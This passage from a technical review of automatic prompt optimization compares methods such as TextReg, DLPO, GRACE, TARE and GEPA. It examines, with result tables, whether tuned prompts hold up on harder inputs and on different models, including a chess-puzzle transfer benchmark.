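TextReg showed the same trade-off. Removing its second stage raised accuracy on the tuning tasks from 88.8% to 90.1% but lowered it on the harder puzzles. A developer who expects only familiar inputs could reasonably leave that stage out.

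### Harder puzzles or a different model?

The main experiment changed the inputs and the model at the same time, so a low score could be due to either. A smaller check in *TextReg* separates them for the seven-object tracking puzzles by tuning and testing on the same model. The results on Llama 3 8B are quite different from those in the main experiment:

| Tracking, 7 objects, Llama 3 8B | Plain prompt | TextGrad | TextReg | TextReg's lead over TextGrad |
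|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 10.3 |
| Tuned on Llama 3 8B | 36.5 | 47.6 | 50.8 | 3.2 |

When the model stayed the same, TextGrad's prompt for three-object problems raised scores on seven-object problems by about 11 points, and TextReg led by 1.7 points on Phi-3.5 Mini. Most of TextReg's lead in the main experiment therefore seems to come from handling the change of model better. This same-model comparison didn't include the deduction puzzles, where TextGrad did worst, so the cause of those losses is unclear.

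Extra computation explains another part of the lead. TextReg made 174 language-model calls per run for criticism and rewriting, compared with 84 for TextGrad. In a control experiment that used 180 calls, TextGrad drafted eight rewrites per round, and a further call picked the one that best addressed the task, without considering length or generality. Averaged over the harder puzzles and the four test models, this raised TextGrad's score from 53.3 to 57.9, compared with 60.2 for TextReg. Choosing among rewrites thus closed two-thirds of the gap, whereas a simple penalty on length closed one-third.

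### Other ways to restrain the optimizer

*DLPO* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapts seven techniques from neural network training to TextGrad. One limits how many sentences the optimizer may add, delete or change in each round. Another protects a random selection of sentences in each round, so that the optimizer can't rewrite the whole prompt in response to a single batch of failures. A third has the optimizer simplify long sentences and delete useless ones.

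The edit limit and the random protection made validation scores steadier during tuning. However, the final recipe drops the random protection and replaces the fixed edit limit with one that starts at 25 to 60 edits and falls by one each round. While the limit is above 10, the instructions encourage bold changes. The recipe also keeps the simplification step, uses contrasts between good and bad earlier prompts, and occasionally accepts a worse prompt when the search gets stuck.

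Peng and colleagues tested this recipe on datasets it wasn't tuned on. They used GPT-4o mini throughout, so these results reflect only a change of inputs. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs. BigGSM contains harder school mathematics problems, MGSM has GSM8K problems in several languages, and MATH covers more advanced mathematics.

| Tuned on | Tested on | Handwritten prompt | TextGrad | DLPO |
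|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGSM | Object counting | 89.0 | 87.3 ± 3.7 | 89.7 ± 1.5 |
| BigGSM | MATH | 72.0 | 69.7 ± 3.5 | 71.3 ± 4.4 |
| BigGSM | GSM8K | 90.3 | 92.7 ± 2.1 | 93.3 ± 3.4 |
| MGSM | Object counting | 89.0 | 77.7 ± 12.0 | 89.3 ± 3.5 |
| MGSM | MATH | 72.0 | 68.8 ± 3.9 | 70.8 ± 2.5 |
| MGSM | BigGSM | 54.4 | 32.5 ± 13.3 | 55.6 ± 1.2 |
| Object counting | GSM8K | 90.3 | 83.3 ± 12.0 | 93.9 ± 0.5 |
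| Object counting | MATH | 72.0 | 72.2 ± 2.6 | 71.9 ± 1.0 |
| Object counting | BigGSM | 54.4 | 44.8 ± 13.6 | 56.7 ± 0.2 |

On these shifted tests, DLPO averaged 1 point above the handwritten prompt and TextGrad 6 points below it. DLPO's results also varied less between runs in most comparisons. But Peng and colleagues tested the last prompt of each run, which may have lowered TextGrad's scores, because its usual procedure rejects rewrites that don't improve the validation score.

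They also tested the simplification step separately, after tuning on GSM8K. It raised accuracy on object counting from 81.0% to 87.2% and on MATH from 67.9% to 70.5%, averaged over six runs. In similar experiments on object counting, the standard deviation between runs was 9 to 14 points, so the 6-point gain could be due to chance.

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRACE, an optimizer that controls what enters the prompt in two ways. Each rewrite draws on three failures and three successes, and the optimizer has to fix the failures while keeping what made the successes work. GRACE then rejects the rewrite unless the validation score improves. After five rejections in a row, a language model compresses the prompt by merging repeated instructions and replacing specific ones with general ones, and the search continues from there.

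A published trace shows this on CommitmentBank, where the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another. Two rewrites added detailed advice about conditional clauses, opinions and pronouns, and the score fell from 94.6% to 92.9% and 91.1%. After rejecting several rewrites, GRACE cut the prompt to little more than an instruction to consider both explicit statements and implications. The score returned to 94.6% and later reached 96.4%.

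The trace illustrates the mechanism clearly but is weak evidence for it, since each step in the score is a difference of only one or two examples. The scores are probably test scores, although Shi and colleagues call them validation scores. They match whole numbers of correct answers out of 56, the size of the test set, but not out of 65, the size of the validation set.

On TREC, a question-classification task with 500 test questions, GRACE scored 94.2% and the best rival method scored 90.6%. Without GRACE's compression step, most of the improvement came early, and performance then stagnated while the prompt kept growing. All of these tests used inputs of the same kind as the tuning examples. Shi and colleagues also reported the best test result among the prompts with the highest validation scores, which makes the scores somewhat too high. The experiments support GRACE as a way to find better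 prompts for a familiar task, but they don't test whether compression helps when the inputs change.

TARE looks for prompts whose exact wording doesn't matter much. In Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, the goal is to minimize the loss of the worst paraphrase:

minimize over p: max L(p′), for every paraphrase p′ close to p

In each round, a language model writes three paraphrases of the current prompt, and TARE runs them on a few examples to find the one that performs worst. Another model call uses that paraphrase's failures to improve the prompt. TARE then keeps whichever prompt, old or new, has the better score on its worst paraphrase. The idea comes from neural networks, which often generalize better when small changes to their weights barely affect the error.

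Wan and colleagues tested TARE on five models, using new questions from the same tasks. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, TARE's lead over TextGrad ranged from 0 to 2.6 points. Some of its leads on the puzzle tasks were larger, but those tests had only 100 questions each.

A prompt that keeps its score when paraphrased can still fail on shifted inputs. A developer could reword the tomato rule in a dozen ways without changing the score, and the rule would still be useless for furniture. TARE protects against prompts that depend on particular wording, while TextReg and GRACE try to remove rules that are too narrow.

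### Changing the examples instead

Another remedy is to change the examples, since a narrow development set tends to produce narrow rules. When Peng and colleagues increased the number of GSM8K tuning examples from 50 to 100, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.3% on object counting and from 65.6% to 69.7% on MATH. The standard deviation on object counting fell from 13.9 points to 0.6. The accuracies are averages over only three runs, but the gains are about as large as those from the simplification step.

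More examples can also make the search harder. *p1* (2026) argues that an optimizer needs prompts to differ clearly in score, and that averaging over many varied questions can hide these differences. It therefore tunes on a small subset of questions where scores differ most between prompts, and reports much better results on reasoning benchmarks. The paper leaves open when performance on such a subset predicts performance on the full range of questions.

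If developers know where a prompt will be used, they can include inputs from that setting when tuning it. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) describes two methods designed for distribution shift. Generalised Prompt Optimisation adds unlabeled inputs from the new group to the tuning, which suits developers who have new questions but no reference answers yet. DRO-InstructZero chooses the instruction with the best worst-case score over a range of distributions near the original one.

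Some gains carry over to different inputs without any special method. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tuned a harness, the software and instructions around an AI agent, in one simulated world of the GAIA2 benchmark and tested it in another with different people and tasks. The default agent completed 51.5% of 112 scenarios. Two harnesses tuned in the same world completed 60.7% and 58.6%, and one tuned in a third world completed 57.4%. The smallest gain is 5.9 points, and the default agent's score had a standard deviation of 4.9 points over three test runs, so chance may account for some of it.

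A developer can also tune the prompt again at regular intervals, but performance still drops for a time after each shift. *PromptOps* (2026) tested this with prompts for a language model that grades other outputs. The model graded a stream of 500 items, and the distribution of reference scores changed partway through. Because the optimizer ran at fixed intervals, an outdated prompt graded about 50 items before the next update. The paper describes performance as recovering, but not fully to its earlier level.

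### Is a long prompt a warning sign?

Prompts tend to keep growing during tuning, often after they have stopped improving. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) found that the development score on HotpotQA rose early and then stayed about level while the prompt kept getting longer. On LiveBench-Math, the longer prompts from later rounds sometimes did worse than those from earlier rounds.

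*TextReg* tracked the same prompt growth and measured accuracy on shifted inputs, averaged over both kinds of seven-object puzzle and two test models. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351 in 12 rounds, and accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts reached 160 tokens and scored 47.0%. REVOLVE's were shorter, at 131 tokens, but scored only 43.9%, so a short prompt won't necessarily generalize well.

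Length doesn't reliably predict failure either. Another experiment used the small model Qwen2.5-7B instead of GPT-4o to write the criticism and rewrites. TextGrad's prompts were longer than those it produced with GPT-4o, at 448 to 572 tokens, but scored 1 to 10 points higher in all four comparisons on five-object puzzles. TextReg's prompts had only 57 to 84 tokens and scored from 0.8 points below TextGrad's to 2.7 points above.

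Long prompts can contain knowledge the task needs. The long prompt from DSPy's AIME run helped with new problems even though it also contained a copied solution to an old one. A developer can distinguish useful advice from copied details by reading each rule and estimating how many of the expected inputs it applies to, but not by counting tokens.

Reading an optimized prompt's rules may not be enough to tell whether its gains will carry over, because a wrong rule can raise the score. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) examined a prompt of more than 49 lines that did especially well on Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. It tested each of the prompt's eight sections alone, then removed them one at a time, and found that the optimizer had added incorrect instructions that improved performance. When the feedback took the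 reference answers into account, it had to allow for "unknown" sometimes being correct, and the prompts usually gained softer advice, such as trying several approaches before giving that answer. If an incorrect instruction steers the model away from "unknown", its benefit depends on how rarely that answer is right, and the gain could become a loss on inputs where "unknown" is correct more often.

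### Which edits help on which tasks?

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns in the edits that prompt optimizers make. They collected successive versions of prompts from MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA, with five models and 11 benchmarks, and recorded how accuracy changed after each edit. The main analysis covers 2,095 edits by MIPROv2. It compares edits that added a given feature with edits that didn't, and weights them to adjust for differences between the prompts before editing, such as length and accuracy.

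Four associations remained after a correction for the large number of comparisons:

| What the edit added | Kind of task | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential tasks | −6.0 points |
| Prompts to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential tasks | +6.2 points |

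The brevity result complicates the case for short prompts. Unlike compressing the prompt, asking for a brief answer shortens the model's reasoning. An optimizer that treats the two as equivalent could remove reasoning steps that a logic problem needs.

Longer prompts were also associated with higher accuracy on sequential and logic tasks and lower accuracy on questions that combine several facts. These associations were not significant after the correction, so they are only suggestive. On the sequential task, longer text was associated with gains and redundant text with losses, which fits the view that content matters more than length.

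The evidence for the four associations is narrower than their labels suggest. Both results for sequential tasks come from one dataset, in which the model joins the last letters of words. The result for mathematics comes mostly from MultiArith, where unadjusted accuracy changed by 27.7 points less after edits with reminders than after other edits. On GSM8K the difference was 1.9 points, based on only 14 edits with reminders.

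The analysis also can't establish that the edits caused the changes. An optimizer may add reminders mainly when a prompt is already doing badly, and it often changes several things at once. In a small experiment by Gong and Wen, adding explicit step-by-step instructions raised a model's accuracy on 25 GSM8K questions from 28% to 60%, even though similar wording in the optimizers' edits was associated with lower mathematics scores. They also combined their estimates into a score meant to predict which kinds of task would benefit from tuning, but a classifier based on that score did worse than guessing on kinds of task left out of the analysis. A developer can use the associations to choose which rules to remove and retest, but not to predict whether a prompt will work on a new task.

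## Do tuned prompts still help on a different model?

Providers replace their models often, and tuning a prompt again can take thousands of rollouts, so developers would like to keep the old prompt after a switch. *TextReg* tested tuned prompts on four new models in its main experiment, but it also made the inputs harder. Several other studies changed only the model, and their results differ on whether tuned prompts still help.

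### How to read a transfer matrix

To build a transfer matrix, researchers tune a prompt on each of several models and then run every prompt on every model. Each row belongs to a source model and each column to a target model. The diagonal cells, where source and target are the same, show the ordinary result of tuning. This invented example has two models and an extra row for the starting prompt:

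| | Run on A | Run on B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 60 | 50 |
| Prompt tuned on A | 72 | 54 |
| Prompt tuned on B | 58 | 62 |

Model B scores 50 with the starting prompt and 54 with the prompt tuned on model A, so the transfer gain is 4 points. Tuning on B itself adds 12 points, so A's prompt achieves a third of that gain. The prompt tuned on B lowers A's score by 2 points.

Each cell needs two comparisons. Comparing the borrowed prompt's score with the starting prompt's shows whether borrowing is better than not tuning. Comparing it with the score of a prompt tuned on the target model shows how much performance the developer loses by not tuning again. Some papers instead compare the borrowed prompt with one that a different optimizer tuned on the target, so the result depends on the quality of both optimizers as well as on how well the prompt transfers.

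### The chess benchmark

In October 2026, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues published *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, which measures transfer on chess puzzles. They split 1,118 puzzles from the website Lichess evenly into training and test sets. The model receives a position as text with a list of legal moves and has to name the best move. A solution takes one to five moves, and the model gets credit only if it finds all of them. Every model started from the same prompt: "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

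The study covers six optimizers and eight models, with three runs of each combination. The optimizers are GEPA, MIPROv2, bootstrapped demonstrations, bootstrapped demonstrations with random search, COPRO and SIMBA. COPRO drafts several instructions and refines the highest-scoring ones. SIMBA runs the same puzzles several times, compares successful attempts with failures, and adds a written rule or a demonstration to the prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is stronger than all eight models at these puzzles, wrote the new instructions. One of the eight, Jev 1.13, picks from a list of moves instead of writing text. SIMBA can't tune it because SIMBA has to vary the randomness of the outputs.

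The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved. The tuned score is the average for the optimizer that did best on that model.

| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimizer | Tuned score | Gain | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | SIMBA | 5.9 | 0.1 | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | GEPA | 9.3 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | GEPA | 10.4 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | GEPA | 12.3 | 0.7 | No |
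| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | GEPA | 16.3 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | SIMBA | 33.9 | 7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | None | 31.7 | 0.0 | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | SIMBA | 32.7 | 0.8 | No |

Tuning produced statistically significant gains on four of the eight models. Lesort and colleagues did not adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons. They compared 43 combinations of model and optimizer with the starting prompt, so about two would pass at the 5% level even if tuning never helped. Fourteen passed, which suggests that most of the gains are real, although any one could be a fluke. The tests also account only for variation between runs on the same puzzles. Flash Lite gained 42 puzzles out of 559 and Jev gained 11, a number that a different set of puzzles could change noticeably.

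#### Moving the prompts between models

Lesort and colleagues ran each model's best prompt unchanged on the other seven models. They used GPT-5.6 Luna only as a target, because its best prompt was the starting prompt. This left seven source models with seven targets each, or 49 pairs. Accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

A prompt's gain on the model it was tuned on was a poor predictor of its effect on other models. The prompt tuned on Flash Lite had by far the largest gain on its own model but lowered the accuracy of five of the seven others. The prompt tuned on Jev raised the accuracy of all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Although Jev is one of the weakest models in the study, its prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, while the best optimizer reached only 16.3% when it tuned on DeepSeek directly. The 16.3% is an average over three prompts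 and Jev's prompt was hand-picked, but DeepSeek's three scores varied too little for this to explain the difference.

GEPA's prompts for Jev raised accuracy on seven models, but the smallest gain, 0.2 points, is only one puzzle out of 559. These prompts average about 3,000 characters, compared with 55 in the starting prompt, and a model has to process the whole prompt for every move. Jev's row also accounts for 7 of the 31 increases. Among the other six source models, accuracy rose in 24 pairs and fell in 16, a much more even split.

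Flash Lite's prompt may have done badly on other models partly because solved positions that help one model can hurt another. All four optimizers that significantly improved Flash Lite can add solved positions to the prompt as demonstrations. On GPT-5.6 Luna, however, bootstrapped demonstrations lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%, the largest loss in the study.

The matrix has two statistical weaknesses. First, Lesort and colleagues picked each source prompt by its accuracy on the test puzzles in a single run, then measured transfer on the same puzzles. A prompt may have been picked partly because its advice happened to suit those 559 puzzles, and that advice could also help other models on them, so the transfer gains may be slightly too high. Second, the significance tests were unadjusted, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 they mean very little. Haiku gave identical answers in all three runs, so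 the researchers marked every nonzero difference in its column as significant. New puzzles would give a cleaner test, and the benchmark includes scripts for making them.

#### From puzzles to play

A better score on puzzles might not make a model better at chess. Lesort and colleagues tested this on three of the models that had improved, using each one's best puzzle prompt. The models played up to ten moves against the chess program Stockfish from ten starting positions: the initial board as White, the initial board as Black, and eight common openings. Three runs of each position gave 30 games per prompt.

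The measure was regret, the difference between Stockfish's evaluation of its own best move and its evaluation of the model's move. Regret is measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value, and lower is better.

| Model | Mean regret | Median regret | Games lost by checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 56 → 53 | 8 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,608 → 4,517 | 47 → 33 | 9 → 6 |
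| Qwen3.8 27B | 7,094 → 7,030 | 71 → 48 | 14 → 9 |

None of the improvements in mean regret was statistically significant. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, because moves that miss or allow a checkmate receive very large penalties and a few games therefore dominate the average. Qwen's mean regret with the starting prompt had a standard deviation of about 2,700 between runs. However, both models were checkmated less often with the tuned prompt.

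The result for Flash Lite is more informative because its scores varied much less. Its puzzle accuracy had risen by more than a quarter, but its mean regret fell by only 3 centipawns, and its illegal or unreadable moves rose from 5 to 10. Across the three models, most of the puzzle gains came from short puzzles, especially checkmates in two moves, which are rarely available in the opening moves of an ordinary game.

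### Eleven models, eleven prompts

A second matrix comes from *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study of when researchers can learn about a closed model by studying an open one. To check whether models respond in the same way to tuned prompts, the team ran GEPA separately on 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and then gave every prompt to every model.

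The task was the hardest part of ANLI, a benchmark in which the model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. On 400 test questions, using a prompt tuned on another model lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average, and most transfers were neutral or harmful. The effect of model A's prompt on model B also did not predict the effect of B's prompt on A.

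A loss of 1.4 points is about six questions out of 400. On average, the borrowed prompts left 90.4% of a model's answers unchanged and altered about 38. If those changes were equally likely to help or hurt, chance alone would typically move a single cell by up to 1.5 points. A single cell is therefore weak evidence. The average over 110 cross-model pairs is more reliable, but the pairs aren't independent, because they all use the same questions and each model's starting score is used in ten of them. The safest reading is that borrowing a prompt brought no general benefit on this task.

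In another experiment, Chlenski and colleagues gave all the models the same ten prompts from one GEPA run on GPT-4.1 and measured how far each prompt moved a model toward or away from each possible answer. One model's shifts explained only about 9% of the variance in another's, so the same prompt changed different answers in different models. Overall agreement between the models still increased, with the variance shared by two models rising from 39% to 48%. A prompt can therefore make models answer more alike overall without correcting the same mistakes in each.

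### Studies with larger transfer gains

#### GEPA from Qwen3-8B to GPT-4.1 Mini

Agrawal and colleagues found an average transfer gain of 9.0 points for GEPA, but the gains differed widely between benchmarks. All scores below are for GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | Tuned on Qwen3-8B | Tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini | Transfer gain | Gain from tuning on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
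| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 65.7 | 69.0 | 27.7 | 31.0 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.3 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 59.3 | 64.1 | 1.1 | 5.9 |

HotpotQA accounts for half of the total gain. On the other five benchmarks, the transferred prompts gained 5.3 points on average, compared with 8.4 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini. The three smallest transfer gains could easily be due to chance, since they correspond to five of 150 attempts on AIME, six test examples on IFBench and one or two problems on LiveBench-Math.

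Unlike in the chess benchmark, prompts' gains on the original model were a good predictor of their gains on the new one. Transfer gains were largest on HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA, the same three benchmarks where the prompts had gained most on the original model, Qwen3-8B (20, 17 and 11 points). However, this compares different tasks for one pair of models, while the chess matrix compares different source models on one task.

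Agrawal and colleagues point out that the prompts GEPA tuned on a different model averaged 62.0 on GPT-4.1 Mini, more than MIPROv2 (58.7) and TextGrad (59.1) averaged after tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Part of that lead comes from GEPA being the stronger optimizer, since it also beat both when all three tuned on the same model. For a developer who already uses GEPA, the relevant comparison is with 65.2, GEPA's average after tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini.

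#### GRACE from DeepSeek-V3 to Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1

Shi and colleagues used GRACE, the optimizer that compresses prompts when progress stalls, to tune prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks. They then ran the prompts unchanged on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They also report results for prompts tuned directly on GPT-4.1.

| Task | Llama: starting prompt | Llama: borrowed prompt | GPT-4.1: starting prompt | GPT-4.1: borrowed prompt | GPT-4.1: tuned on itself |
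|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 72.5 | 75.5 | 43.0 | 52.0 | 94.5 |
| Translation errors | 70.0 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 80.7 | 85.0 |
| Sarcasm | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Movie recommendation | 69.3 | 92.9 | 75.0 | 92.1 | 97.1 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 85.3 | 92.0 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 |
| Average | 77.9 | 85.2 | 74.3 | 80.2 | 93.8 |

Prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 raised scores by 16.7 points on that model, but by only 7.2 points on Llama and 5.9 on GPT-4.1. Tuning directly on GPT-4.1 raised its score by 19.5 points, more than three times the improvement from the transferred prompts.

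The share of the gain that carried over varied greatly by task. On GPT-4.1, the tuned prompts kept 17 of a possible 22 points on movie recommendation but 9 of a possible 52 on geometric shapes, where the model names the figure that a series of drawing commands produces. On epistemic reasoning, which asks whether one statement follows from another, the same prompt raised Llama's score by 27 correct answers out of 400 and lowered GPT-4.1's by 18.

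Prompts from PromptAgent, a rival optimizer, transferred less well than GRACE's, gaining 2.1 points on Llama and 2.4 on GPT-4.1. GRACE's prompts also scored higher on the model they were tuned on, so the difference may reflect their overall quality more than their portability. If Shi and colleagues chose these prompts partly by test score, as they did in their main experiments, the transfer scores could be slightly too high, for the same reason as in the chess benchmark.

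#### CMVF among vision-language models

*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. Most prompt optimizers use the question, the model's answer and the correct answer, but not the image. The paper's method, CMVF, has a second model examine the images from questions that were answered wrongly and turn repeated oversights into a checklist. For charts, the resulting prompt instructs the model to read the axis labels, units and legend before comparing values.

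The researchers tuned prompts on three models and ran them on a fourth, Qwen3.5-4B. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Prompt | Tuned on | Score on Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | Qwen3.5-4B | 70.3 |
| CMVF | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.5 |
| CMVF variant without access to images | Qwen3.5-4B | 71.9 |
| DSPy | Qwen3.5-4B | 72.0 |
| CMVF | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 72.1 |
| CMVF | Phi-3.5-vision | 73.1 |
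| CMVF | Qwen3.5-4B | 75.0 |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that all three borrowed prompts beat the one that TextGrad tuned on the target model. The borrowed prompts scored higher in 20 of 24 comparisons on single benchmarks. But these differences aren't transfer gains, because they are measured against another optimizer's prompt rather than the starting prompt. The borrowed prompts did about as well as prompts tuned on the target by DSPy or by CMVF without images. Tuning the full version of CMVF on the target added another 1.9 to 3.5 points.

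How well the borrowed prompts worked depended on the benchmark. On questions about charts, two of the three beat the prompt tuned on Qwen3.5-4B. On RealWorldQA, which has questions about real-world scenes, all three scored 4 to 7 points lower than that prompt. This may be because a chart checklist probably helps almost any model, while different models may miss different things in a street scene.

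Transfer may have been easier here because Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the target's own family, wrote all the prompts, including those for LLaVA and Phi. In the GEPA experiment, by contrast, Qwen3-8B both wrote and ran the prompts, and the target model came from another company.

#### Sets of prompts for creative writing

Transfer is harder to define when success has several parts. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced SEPO, which tunes a set of standing instructions and picks one at random for each response, to make a model's creative answers less alike. With three open models and four tasks, SEPO raised average ratings on a five-point scale from 1.9 to 3.4 for diversity and from 1.0 to 3.3 for novelty, but the average rating for quality fell from 3.7 to 3.3.

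These figures measure SEPO's benefit over ordinary sampling, not whether that benefit transfers to another model. SEPO chooses each instruction because it makes the model respond differently than it does to the instructions already in the set. Another model might respond to several of them in nearly the same way. Its responses would then be less diverse even if each one were still good, so an average quality score alone could miss the loss. Partial retention would mean keeping some of the gains in diversity and novelty without a further drop in quality.

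### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how much the prompts had improved the models they were tuned on. Prompts from GEPA and GRACE had raised scores on their source models by an average of 9.6 and 16.7 points, respectively. In the chess benchmark, three of the seven source models (GPT-4o Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Muse Spark) had no significant gain from any optimizer. Those three supplied 21 of the 49 cross-model pairs, and a prompt that barely helps its own model has little gain to transfer. But the size of the original gain can't explain all of the disagreement, because Flash Lite's prompt greatly improved its own model's results and still did harm on other models.

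The gain also depends on how much room the target model has to improve. GPT-4.1 already scored 93.7% on sarcasm, and even tuning the prompt on GPT-4.1 itself added only 2 points. But a prompt can't always raise a low score. The eight models tested on chess puzzles initially solved between 6% and 32% of them, and for seven of those models the best optimizer added about 2 points or less. Chess puzzles often require calculating several moves ahead, an ability that written advice can't easily supply. On HotpotQA, by contrast, GPT-4.1 Mini could already write good search queries, and the tuned prompt added an explanation of what the second search was for. Even when a prompt can raise a model's score, one tuned on a different model may not, as GPT-4.1's results on geometric shapes show.

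The strength of the starting prompt affects every transfer gain, but it doesn't explain the contrast between the chess and HotpotQA results, because both systems began with very short instructions. The chess prompt still stated the whole task in one sentence and came with a list of legal moves and a description of the required output, while HotpotQA's starting prompts didn't explain how the two searches should fit together. Lesort and colleagues deliberately kept their prompt minimal and did not test whether tuning would beat the best handwritten prompt for each model. With a stronger starting prompt, some of the positive cells in the matrix might turn negative.

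The type of task may also matter. The average loss in Chlenski and colleagues' matrix and GRACE's one clear loss on GPT-4.1 both occurred on tasks about whether one statement follows from another. These tasks have two or three fixed answers, and a model may choose one of them too readily. A tuned prompt could correct that habit in the source model but push a target model without the habit too far the other way. Advice on finding a missing fact, as in the HotpotQA prompts, carries less of this risk. No study has tested this idea by comparing the two types of task with the same models and optimizer, and the GRACE prompt that hurt GPT-4.1 helped Llama.

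The most favorable results come from researchers testing their own optimizers. Agrawal and colleagues tested transfer on one pair of models, Shi and colleagues on two, and Liu and colleagues on three. The chess benchmark covers 49 pairs and *Surrogate Fidelity* covers 110, both using existing optimizers. With only one to three pairs, the choice of models can decide the result. In the chess matrix, for example, Jev's row shows success on all seven models, while Flash Lite's row shows harm on five.

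GEPA's average effect on other models was +9.0 points in the experiment by its inventors, Agrawal and colleagues, and −1.4 in Chlenski and colleagues' experiment. This gap is not evidence that the inventors chose their model pairs for the results, because the experiments also differed in setup. Agrawal and colleagues tuned systems with several modules on most of their benchmarks and used up to about 7,000 rollouts on each, while Chlenski and colleagues tuned a single prompt for a classification task in 20 steps. An independent team could separate these explanations by running a full matrix of model pairs on HotpotQA, where the reported transfer gain is largest.

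## Why does a prompt suit one model, and what should be done when the model changes?

A tuned prompt can raise a score in at least four ways, some of which carry over to a new model better than others. The prompt may correct a default of the model it was tuned on, such as its answer format. It may warn against that model's typical mistakes, or include demonstrations that the model produced. It may also state knowledge about the task, which should help any model able to use it. Most tuned prompts combine these, so a gain on a new model isn't enough to show which one caused it.

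### Correcting a model's defaults

All six methods that Zhang and colleagues tested beat the starting prompt on HelpSteer2 with Claude Haiku 4.5, but only one did with Amazon Nova Lite. On Feedback-Bench, four methods beat the starting prompt with Nova Lite and only one did with Haiku. A team that tested only one of these models would have picked the wrong task to tune for the other.

If Haiku gained on HelpSteer2 because it doesn't write JSON by default, Nova Lite may have a different default or may not follow the format reliably even when asked. Feedback-Bench accepts ordinary prose, so format doesn't explain Nova Lite's gains there, though a slightly low baseline score could account for some of them.

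Models also differ in whether they reason before answering by default. Gaus, Aali and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust Evaluation of Language Models*, tested four models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a public leaderboard that gives every model the same prompt. Asking for reasoning before the answer raised average accuracy by 4 to 6 points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. On o3 Mini, which already reasons before it answers, average accuracy fell by half a point.

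Such differences can change which model looks better. On three of the seven benchmarks, two models swapped places when each used the prompt that suited it best:

| Benchmark | Models compared | With HELM's prompt | With each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 Mini | 76.3, 77.1 | 80.6, 78.4 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1, 84.0 | 90.7, 84.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 Mini | 21.0, 34.0 | 35.3, 34.7 |

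The new order is clear only on GSM8K, because the final differences on the other two benchmarks are within the margins of error. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations, the main finding is that a 13-point gap disappeared. None of this required tuning, since Gaus and colleagues would have seen all three pairs swap places just by adding the request for reasoning to an untuned prompt. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the untuned reasoning prompt scored 68.5%, and DSPy's optimizers raised that to only 68.6%.

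### Answering a model's typical errors

In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) built prompts from a model's mistakes. Four small Qwen and Gemma models answered programming questions with reasoning on and off. GPT-5.4 Mini examined the cases where reasoning had changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse, and GPT-5.4 condensed its findings into about 56 tokens of advice. The researchers then ran each prompt on its own model and on the other three, with reasoning off.

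| Task | Gain from the model's own prompt | Gain from another model's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which error a program raises | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Writing code | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Working out a program's input | 3.5 | −0.7 |
| Working out a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| All evaluations | 3.5 | 1.3 |

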